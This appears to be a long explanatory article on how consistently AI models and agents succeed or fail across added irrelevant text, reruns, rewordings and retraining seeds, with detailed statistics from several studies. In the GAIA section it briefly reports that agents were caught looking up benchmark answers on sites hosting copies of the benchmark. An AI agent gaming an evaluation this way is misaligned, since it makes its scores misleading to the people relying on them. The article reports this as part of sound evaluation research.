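Noisy estimates could hide a real correlation between models, so the researchers also checked how reliable their estimates were. They split each model's answers into two random halves and calculated the changes separately from each half. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

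The worst-hit questions also differed widely between models. Zhang and colleagues listed the tenth of questions that the added text harmed most for each model. For pairs of models, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.09 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.05 for random lists. In a test of 500 questions, two lists of 50 would share about eight questions, compared with five by chance. The lists of most improved questions overlapped just as little.

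Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. Three models flagged questions that seemed to have more than one reading or to lack necessary information, and the number of flags a question received was unrelated to the change in GPT-5.4's success probability.

The model's uncertainty, measured as p0(1 − p0), was a better predictor of the size of the change. Estimating both from the same answers exaggerates the correlation between them. For example, if the model misses a question once in 20 tries by chance, that miss makes the model seem uncertain and also makes its performance seem to have changed. When Zhang and colleagues used separate answers for the two estimates, the correlation fell from 0.66 (on a log-odds scale) to 0.21. They estimate that noise would have limited the measured correlation to about 0.43 even if the relationship were perfect. Uncertainty barely predicted whether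 the change would be a gain or a loss.

The link with confidence is clearer for the dates. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 84% when the answer stayed the same all year, and 42% when it changed at some point. Part of this gap is to be expected, since the top option can change only if another comes close to it. But confidence isn't a safe guide for every model, as Google's Gemma 3 4B gave an average of 89% to answers that changed.

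Zhang and colleagues also tried random real tokens, random web pages and earlier questions with their answers. Each type caused instability, and earlier questions caused the most. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by different types of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so the affected questions partly overlap.

Some of this overlap may be an artifact of sampling noise. If every type of added text was compared with the same 20 baseline answers, chance variation in those answers would shift all the measured changes in the same direction. Judging by GPT-5.4's reliability on the two benchmarks, this alone could produce a correlation of about 0.2 on SimpleQA, but less than 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the average correlation was 0.70, and this result has no sampling noise because it is based on the probability the model gives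 to the right option.

The length of the text also matters, though even ten tokens of nonsense had an effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. For GPT-5.4, ten and 100 tokens affected many of the same questions (a correlation of 0.59), but there was little overlap between ten and 10,000 tokens (0.08). Testing a model with short text would therefore be of little use for predicting which questions long text will affect.

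### Does reasoning help?

Models are usually more stable when they reason through a question before answering. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, which requires less reasoning, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8% to 7.6%. Turning on low-effort reasoning produced a similarly large improvement in GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, most calculation errors were gone, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

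Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found instead that step-by-step answers made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to the date. Sampling noise is another possible explanation for this result. They sampled longer answers at each model's usual temperature with a fixed random seed, so repeating the same prompt gave the same text. But when a new date changes the probabilities, the same random numbers can select different words, much as a new seed would. The variation between dates therefore includes sampling noise, as do the gaps of up to 14 points that they report on GSM8K.

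The benefits of reasoning are more seriously limited on problems that need a lot of it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models they tested reasoned less and solved fewer problems. GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning length fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

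Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Without the nonsense, it needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning for those questions. The two studies used different text and different questions, but Rodionov and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own set. When they ran 30 of the problems 50 times in each condition, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

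When an extract from Shakespeare came before the question, the models reasoned less, mainly because they did less checking. For Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter, and the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. The extract did not seem to confuse the models. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, a model at most noted that the extract was irrelevant and then continued with the problem.

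To see whether more checking would help, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the models' reasoning on the olympiad problems. This raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still there. When they removed the Shakespeare text before the model continued from the same reasoning, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% the model scored without any added text. So the irrelevant text made the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

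### Training can increase instability

Later stages of training often make a model more accurate but less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. On MMLU, with 1,000 tokens of nonsense before each question, instability rose from 3.7% in the base model to 6.3% in the further-trained version for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 6.7% to 8.4% for Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, while its accuracy improved by 20 points.

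The further training also changed which questions the added text affected. For Gemma, the correlation between the text's effects on the base model and on the later version was 0.01, so the two versions were no more alike in this respect than two unrelated models.

These figures measure changes in the probability of the right option, so they don't necessarily mean that more answers changed. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can show a very large change when it switches to another.

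### Newer models

The results for models released since are less detailed, because they are total scores and not counts of flips. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over information buried in very long texts. Changing the type of irrelevant text had no clear effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which scored between 41% and 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 72% and 88%, but no two types of text differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 60% as the text grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, but this drop was not significant either.

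*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) counted how often models changed their verdicts on whether portraits were real or AI-generated. The text added before the question was relevant to the task, since it consisted of labelled examples. Across five different sets of examples, GPT-5.6-terra's verdicts flipped on 36.7% of the portraits and Gemma 4 31B's on 29%, although Gemma's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

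Those rates include the variation between identical runs, which can account for most of the changed verdicts. In a direct comparison for GPT-5.5, new examples changed 11.4% of the verdicts, and rerunning with the same examples changed 9.1%.

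## Giving an agent the same task again

Most of the experiments so far tested a model's answer to a single question. An agent works in a loop instead. The model reads a task and chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code. A program called a scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt. The model then chooses another action, and this repeats until the model decides the task is finished.

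Small differences can grow in such a loop because each action affects what the model reads next. If two runs word a search query slightly differently, the search may return different pages, and from then on the runs have different prompts. A long task also gives the agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish 67% of the time.

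### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often a repeat changes the result. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, reading files or running code. An answer must match the stored one exactly. People typically get more than 90% right.
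- **τ-bench** (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service. The agent books, changes and cancels flights, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

The researchers planned to run each task five times with its original instructions and to try five reworded versions. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. Besides the batching and rounding described earlier, the agent's surroundings can vary between runs, because GAIA uses the live web and τ-bench has a simulated customer talk to the agent. A different outcome may therefore be caused by something other than the model being tested.

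Faults in a test can also make an agent fail the same task every time. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, some of them in the answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original 50 tasks and 71.8% on those 26. On GAIA, a missing software component had made the agent fail every task involving an Excel file, according to the researchers' results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The researchers also caught agents looking up the answers on sites that host copies of the benchmark. They fixed the Excel problem and blocked common copies before producing the final results, which are used here unless stated otherwise.

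### Outcome consistency

Their measure of whether success and failure repeat is

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and the disagreement rate D is the mean of 2p(1 − p), exact values of p would give

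outcome consistency = 1 − 2D

The hypothetical Models A, B and C from the start would score 1, 0.36 and 0.80.

With only a few runs, the score comes out too high. A task with p = 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't succeed exactly half the time. They succeed two or three times with a chance of 20/32, for a score of 0.04, and once or four times with a chance of 10/32, for a score of 0.36. The remaining 2/32 is the chance that all five agree, for a score of 1. The average is 0.2. In general, testing with k runs shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by a factor of (k − 1)/k, so an unbiased estimate is

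D = (1 − outcome consistency)/2 × k/(k − 1)

The researchers chose the uncorrected version because they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what further runs would do. It replaced a faulty formula in their preprint, which still appears in a March 2026 copy of Princeton's *Methodology* page. The old formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the old scores are the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page listed a score of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.423, or 11 tasks, so its five runs disagreed on more than half of the tasks.

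The current τ-bench figures seem to come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3). Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The consistency score of 0.829 also matches what three runs would give if five tasks had mixed results. The number of runs affects the correction for bias, since a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.33 on average with three runs.

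### How many failures come back

The repeat-failure rates in the table are calculated from the outcome consistencies on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Each consistency is first converted to D, the chance that two runs of the same task have different outcomes. The repeat-failure rate is then 1 − D/(2e), where e is the error rate. The table assumes five runs per task. With only three, the repeat-failure rates would be one to seven percentage points lower.

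| Model, on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Repeat-failure rate | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 76% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 78% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 66% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 80% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 94% | 87% |

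With three runs of τ-bench, the tasks that a model passed in some runs and failed in others can be counted. For Google's models, this number can be calculated from the accuracies on Princeton's *Provider* page and the consistency scores averaged over both benchmarks. Only one whole number fits these figures in each case.

| Model, on τ-bench | Accuracy | Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | Repeat-failure rate | Rate expected by chance |
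|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 6 | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 4 | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 | 69% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 10 | 55% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 6 | 81% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 7 | 89% | 79% |

The τ-bench rates are rough because the best models failed only 14 to 16 of their 78 runs. Still, on both benchmarks most failures recurred when the agent repeated the task, and for all but the weakest models they recurred far more often than expected by chance. A smaller share recurred than in Rane's test of short answers, where a small model restarted at temperature zero repeated about 95% of its failures. The models and tasks differ too much to tell how much of this gap comes from the agent's loop.

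GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. When it failed a task, it was less likely than GPT-5.2 to fail again on another run.

Agents vary in how they reach a result as well as in the result itself. Rabanser and colleagues compared runs of the same task by their mix of actions (how many searches, file reads and so on) and by the order of those actions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order, where 1 means identical runs. The other models were also more consistent in the mix than in the order, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". An agent can still reach consistent outcomes when the order of its actions varies. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.55 for order, about the same as GPT-5.5, but its outcomes were much more consistent.

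### Success once and success every time

Researchers also often report repeated runs as pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k runs, or pass^k, the share that it completes in all k. These measures correspond to any-wording and all-wordings accuracy, but for reruns instead of rewordings.

The three hypothetical models all have 80% accuracy, but their results over five runs are very different. Model A completes 80% of tasks at least once and the same 80% every time. Model B, with p = 0.8 on every task, completes nearly 100% at least once but only 33% every time. Model C completes 89% at least once and 71% every time.

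On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had 16 failed runs and five mixed tasks, so it must have either failed two tasks every time and completed 19 every time, or failed three and completed 18. Its accuracy was 79.5%, while its pass@3 was 92% or 88% and its pass^3 was 73% or 69%. Pass@3 is relevant to someone who can check the work and try again, but an airline that lets the agent change bookings without review should care more about pass^3.

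The gap between accuracy and pass^k shows that some tasks are unstable, but it doesn't show how often failures repeat. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a company's own study, reports that pass^5 was 11 to 23 points below the single-run score for most models. If an agent fails a task at least once in five runs, its success rate on that task is at most 80%, and the task counts as zero in pass^5. Gaps of that size therefore mean that at least 14% to 29% of the tasks had mixed results. Tasks that the agents never completed add nothing to either score, so the gap doesn't show how many of the other failures were on such tasks.

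When a study reports pass^2, the repeat-failure rate does follow, because the share of tasks that fail twice is 1 − 2 × accuracy + pass^2. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, ran agents twice on simulated office and shopping tasks, with these results for one type of agent when no tool faults were injected:

| Type of task | Accuracy | Success in both runs | Failure in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
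| Scheduling | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Travel | 87.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Customer support | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| E-commerce | 87.5% | 75.0% | 0% |

The table probably describes only a handful of failures, although at face value none of them repeated, which would make these agents the least predictable in any of the studies. The smallest numbers of tasks that fit the percentages are four for travel, six for support and four for e-commerce, which would mean three failures in total. The percentages also don't fit the stated design of five tasks per category, since 75% of five is not a whole number, and neither is 75% of the 15 versions produced by three levels of rewording.

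Gupta also writes that single-run accuracy overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest difference in the table is 12.5 points, or 17% of the lower figure.

### Are smaller models steadier?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety. They suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

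Google's models fit the finding only weakly. On GAIA, the smaller Flash models were about level with the Pro models of similar age. Outcome consistency was 0.84 and 0.83 for the newer pair and 0.73 for both older models. On τ-bench, each Flash model had two fewer mixed tasks out of 26 than its Pro counterpart.

A simpler explanation for Claude 3 Haiku's high score is that an agent that almost always fails will almost always get the same result. If all GAIA tasks were equally hard for it, so that its few successes were luck, its accuracy of 12.9% would still produce an outcome consistency of about 0.64 with five runs. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5 is 0.25. Correcting for chance, as error consistency does, gives about 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.46 for GPT-5.5. Haiku then drops from joint first place to the middle, while GPT-5.5 remains unusually inconsistent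 for its accuracy.

The paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the corrected formula isn't, because it compares each task's variance with 0.25, the largest possible for any task, and doesn't adjust for how often the agent succeeds overall. The same problem affects the comparison of easy and hard tasks. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, although the researchers had expected tasks of medium difficulty to be the most variable. Some models became more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

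### A perfect score for robustness

To measure the effect of rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They then calculated

prompt robustness = accuracy on the reworded tasks / accuracy on the original tasks

and counted any result above 1 as 1. On GAIA the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the researchers conclude that rewording affects some models much more than others.

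Like any comparison of accuracies, this ratio can't detect flips that cancel out. In Princeton's GAIA results, one agent with an accuracy of 34.4% has a prompt robustness of 1.00 but an outcome consistency of 0.58, which means that about 26% of its outcomes would differ between two runs of the same wording. At least as many would differ between two wordings, unless its outcomes were more consistent on the reworded tasks.

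Dividing by the original accuracy also makes weak models look fragile. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest prompt robustness on GAIA, 0.66, because its accuracy fell from 12.9% to about 8.5%, a net loss of about seven tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more tasks, about 16, but scored 0.88. Capping the ratio at 1 adds a smaller distortion. Even if rewording had no effect, chance would push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap would lower the ratios above 1 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so the average score would be less than 1.

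A low score still gives a minimum for how many outcomes changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 0.69 corresponds to a loss of 14 or 15 points, so at least that share of its outcomes changed. Some rewordings may also have made tasks easier. In one of the paper's examples, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version is to find the population of Paris.

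The researchers used the same capped ratio to test agents against tool failures, such as timeouts, and against changes in data format. Most models scored close to 1 on both. The researchers call it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not with rephrased instructions. The scores support that comparison for accuracy, but don't show whether the agents completed the same tasks when the tools were faulty.

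### Confidence after the task

Unstable failures would matter less if an agent could identify them. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they assessed the ratings in two ways. Calibration compares the stated confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

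Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but progress in discrimination varied by benchmark. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a better calibration score than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.79 vs. 0.63) but a much worse discrimination score (0.57 vs. 0.77).

Discrimination on τ-bench generally improved in newer models. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 0.41, which means it tended to be more confident when it had failed (Princeton, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 (Princeton, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. These differences are uncertain because there were so few tasks. The paper also reports that for most models, discarding low-confidence results on τ-bench raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

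### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement, because accuracy alone can't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. One objection they answer is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, which would make a separate measurement unnecessary. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

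The GAIA results support this reply, because three agents with similar accuracies (30.8% to 33.2%) had outcome consistencies of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.73. The objection is partly right about outcome consistency, which has to approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. At 95% accuracy it can't be below 0.81, even if every failure is random. But high accuracy doesn't set a minimum for the repeat-failure rate.

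The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. The researchers answer that users of their framework can weight each measure to suit the application, or leave it out.

Outcome consistency is as high for an agent that always fails a task as for one that always succeeds, and changing the weights doesn't fix this. If an update raises an agent's chance of completing a task from 0 to 0.5, its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0, even though a user who can check the result and try again is better off.

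## Training the same model again with a new seed

Unlike rewording a question or rerunning an agent, retraining produces a different model. Even when the data and settings stay the same, a new training seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data. Someone who knows where the old model fails therefore can't assume that the new one fails on the same inputs.

The two most detailed experiments on retraining with a new seed are now dated. One, from 2021, used BERT, a 2018 model that sorts text into categories instead of writing answers. The other, from 2023, used small image-recognition networks. Researchers could train these models dozens or thousands of times, which is far harder with a current language model.

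### Fifty copies of BERT

BERT learns first from a large amount of general text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models with different seeds at each of five sizes, from BERT-Mini with 4 layers to BERT-Large with 24. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 50 models per size. Their main task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

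Two BERT-Base models (12 layers) with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave different predictions on 8.5% of the inputs. When the pretraining seeds also differed, the models disagreed on 10.6%. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across models was only 0.2 points. On most inputs, all 50 models were right or all 50 were wrong.

BERT-Base's error rate on MNLI was 18.7%. The formula 1 − D/(2e) gives a repeat-failure rate of at least 77% for a new fine-tuning seed and at least 72% when both seeds change. These are lower limits because MNLI has three labels, so some predictions could have changed from one wrong label to another.

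The limits are probably close to the true rates. Zhong and colleagues split the error into bias and variance, as Hägele and colleagues later did for repeated answers. The variance is the average of p(1 − p), so doubling it gives D. For BERT-Base, the variance from both seeds together is 5.3%, so D is 10.6%, which equals the share of predictions that differed. The other model sizes match almost as well, which suggests that Zhong and colleagues counted only changes between right and wrong.

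| Model, on MNLI | Error rate | Repeat-failure rate, new fine-tuning seed | Repeat-failure rate, both seeds new | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | 25.6% | 86% | 79% | 26% |
| BERT-Base | 18.7% | 77% | 72% | 19% |
| BERT-Large | 16.1% | 73% | 69% | 16% |

The larger models repeated a smaller share of their failures. Between BERT-Mini and BERT-Large, the error that the copies had in common (bias) fell from 20.3 to 11.1 percentage points, while the error that depended on the seed (variance) hardly changed, from 5.3 to 5.0.

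Most of this variation came from fine-tuning (4.3 of BERT-Base's 5.3 points). Changing the pretraining seed had a smaller effect, even though pretraining takes much more computation.

### Inputs on which the larger model is worse

This instability makes it hard to tell whether a larger model has introduced new failures. Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT-Large model with one BERT-Base model. On 7% of inputs, only the larger model was right, and on 4.5%, only the smaller one was. The 4.5% is not evidence of new failures, because two BERT-Base models with different seeds would also each fail on about 5% of inputs that the other got right.

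Zhong and colleagues therefore compared the models' instance accuracy, the share of copies of a given size that get an input right. This is the success probability p, taken over training seeds. With a limited number of copies, some inputs will still appear to get worse by luck, so they estimated how many:

1. They combined the five fine-tuned copies of each pretrained model, which left ten independent sets of predictions per size.
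2. They counted the inputs on which instance accuracy was lower for the large model by at least some threshold, such as 40 points.
3. They formed two mixed groups, each with five sets from the small model and five from the large one, and counted the inputs on which one group trailed the other by the same threshold. The groups have the same make-up, so only luck can separate them.
4. They subtracted the share found in step 3 from the share found in step 2.

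The result is a lower limit on the share of inputs on which the large model really is worse. If the large model is at least as good as the small one on an input, it can look 40 points worse only when chance variation outweighs any real advantage it has. Neither mixed group has a real advantage over the other, so gaps of 40 points are at least as common between them. Step 3 therefore finds at least as many false alarms as step 2 is likely to contain.

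Instance accuracy fell by at least 40 points from BERT-Mini to BERT-Large on 4.22% of the MNLI inputs, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. The difference implies that the large model was worse on at least 3.87% of inputs, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. On 0.48% of the inputs, all ten sets from the small model were right and all ten from the large model were wrong, which would almost never happen by chance.

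Wrong labels could cause this, because a better model loses marks when the label is wrong. One of the researchers checked a sample of labels without knowing which group each input came from, and found the label clearly correct for 66% of the inputs on which the large model was worse by at least 90 points, compared with 86% of the other inputs. Wrong labels therefore explain some of the losses, but the researchers couldn't find a pattern in the rest. Making a model larger can add persistent failures as well as remove them, which is also a concern with successive commercial releases.

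### Are some seeds lucky?

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The task was CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 small images in ten categories. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

Choosing the seed with the best test score would bring almost no benefit on new images. Jordan tested whether some seeds produce better networks by splitting the test images into two halves of 5,000 and comparing each network's scores on the two. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

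The result depends on training the networks for long enough. With only 4 passes through the training data instead of 64, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some networks really were better than others.

### Why the score is steady while the failures move

Jordan's explanation is that after full training, errors on different images are nearly independent across runs, so a network that fails on one image is about as likely as usual to fail on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right, and 60.7% got another right. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% (36.2% × 60.7%) would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

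The error rate on the test then behaves like the average of 10,000 tosses of biased coins. If εᵢ is the chance that a newly trained network fails on image i, and n is the number of images, then

variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image that half of the networks fail adds 0.25 to the sum, one that 1% fail adds about 0.01, and one that all fail adds nothing. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149.

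The same formula also shows how many individual outcomes change between runs. Squaring 0.00145 and multiplying by n², or 100 million, gives a sum of about 210. The expected number of images that one run gets right and the other gets wrong is twice this sum, or about 420, which is 4.2% of the test.

An average network fails on 558 images. Another network trained with a new seed fails on about 348 of the same images, plus about 210 that the first got right. The repeat-failure rate is therefore about 62%, compared with 5.6% expected by chance.

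The accuracy barely changes because the flips go in both directions and mostly cancel. With 420 independent flips, the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of √420, or about 20 images, which is 0.2 points of accuracy. A larger test gives a steadier score even though the same share of outcomes flips. On a similar test with 100,000 images, there would be 4,200 flips, but the standard deviation of the difference would be only 65 images, or 0.065 points.

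### When errors move together

A model's errors on different questions are not always independent. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 points for BERT-Large. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited supply of test questions, where independent errors would average out, the standard deviation would fall to 0.21 points for BERT-Base but only to 2.08 points for BERT-Large, so some BERT-Large runs were much better than others.

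Subtracting the variance that remains (0.21² or 2.08²) from the total leaves the part due to individual test questions, which determines the number of flips. Two runs of BERT-Base would differ in correctness on about 21% of the 1,725 test questions, and two runs of BERT-Large on about 24%. The two models are almost equally unstable on individual questions, but BERT-Large's flips more often go in the same direction within a run, which makes its score vary more.

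*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported substantial gains from fine-tuning many times and keeping the best result. Jordan's results support this approach for BERT-Large. But for BERT-Base, the 15% of seeds that did best on the validation questions scored only 0.09 points above average on the test questions.

Errors were also correlated when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The estimated standard deviation in their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. The reason for this difference is unknown.

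### Disagreement that equals the error rate

Two networks trained with different seeds often disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues measured this with image-recognition networks in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). In one experiment with CIFAR-10, the average error rate was 33.5%, and two networks that differed only in the order of their training data disagreed on 30.2% of the test images. A researcher could therefore estimate a network's error rate from unlabelled images by training it twice and counting the disagreements.

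Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the trained networks, taken as a group, are calibrated. This means, for example, that of all the images that 70% of the networks label "cat", 70% really are cats. If the only other label is "dog", the rates on those images are:

- **Disagreement.** One network picks "cat" and the other "dog" with a chance of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.
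- **Error.** Of these images, 70% are cats, which 30% of the networks get wrong, and 30% are dogs, which 70% get wrong. The error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%.

The same calculation works for any other percentage, so the two rates are equal over the whole test, as if the correct label were the prediction of one more network.

For a task with two labels, this fixes the repeat-failure rate at 50%, whatever the accuracy. Every disagreement is a flip, so D equals e and the rate is 1 − e/(2e). A model with 99% accuracy would repeat only half of its failures after retraining if it is calibrated in this sense. With more labels, some disagreements are between two wrong answers, so D is smaller than e and the rate is above 50%, as in Jordan's experiment.

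BERT does not fit this pattern. When both seeds differed, exactly one of two BERT-Base models was right on 10.6% of the MNLI inputs, and both were wrong on 13.4%. Each input has only two wrong labels, so two wrong predictions differ at most half the time on average. The models therefore disagreed on at most 17.3% of the inputs (10.6% + 6.7%), which is less than their error rate of 18.7%. The true figure was probably lower, since models often repeat the same wrong label. Using disagreement to estimate BERT's error rate would have given too low a figure.

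In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the method is circular, because checking whether the networks are calibrated on new data requires the correct labels that the method is meant to do without. They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement increases, so the estimate is least reliable where it would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in advance when calibration will hold. In their tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the disagreement and error rates stayed close for many combinations of training and test images, but not for all.

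### Starting weights or data order?

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one team that found a seed's effect comes more from the starting weights than from the data order, and another that found the opposite.

The disagreement may matter little, because either change alone can produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a language model with 300 million parameters five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added together, the figure for both would have been about 0.0105.

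Summers and Dinneen showed that changing a single bit in one starting weight could cause as much variation as changing the whole seed. Jordan later confirmed this, but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. Training magnifies small differences, so fixing one source of randomness does little to make a model fail on the same inputs if another source remains.

### Language models trained from scratch

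The best public evidence on models that write text comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

The models' individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical answers. If a model spread its answers evenly over four options, two seeds would then give different answers to about 37.5% of the questions. If the model were also 50% accurate, its repeat-failure rate would be at least 62%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

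Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues cite research showing that language models at first rely mainly on how common each word is. Models trained with different seeds would learn much the same word frequencies, which may explain the early agreement.

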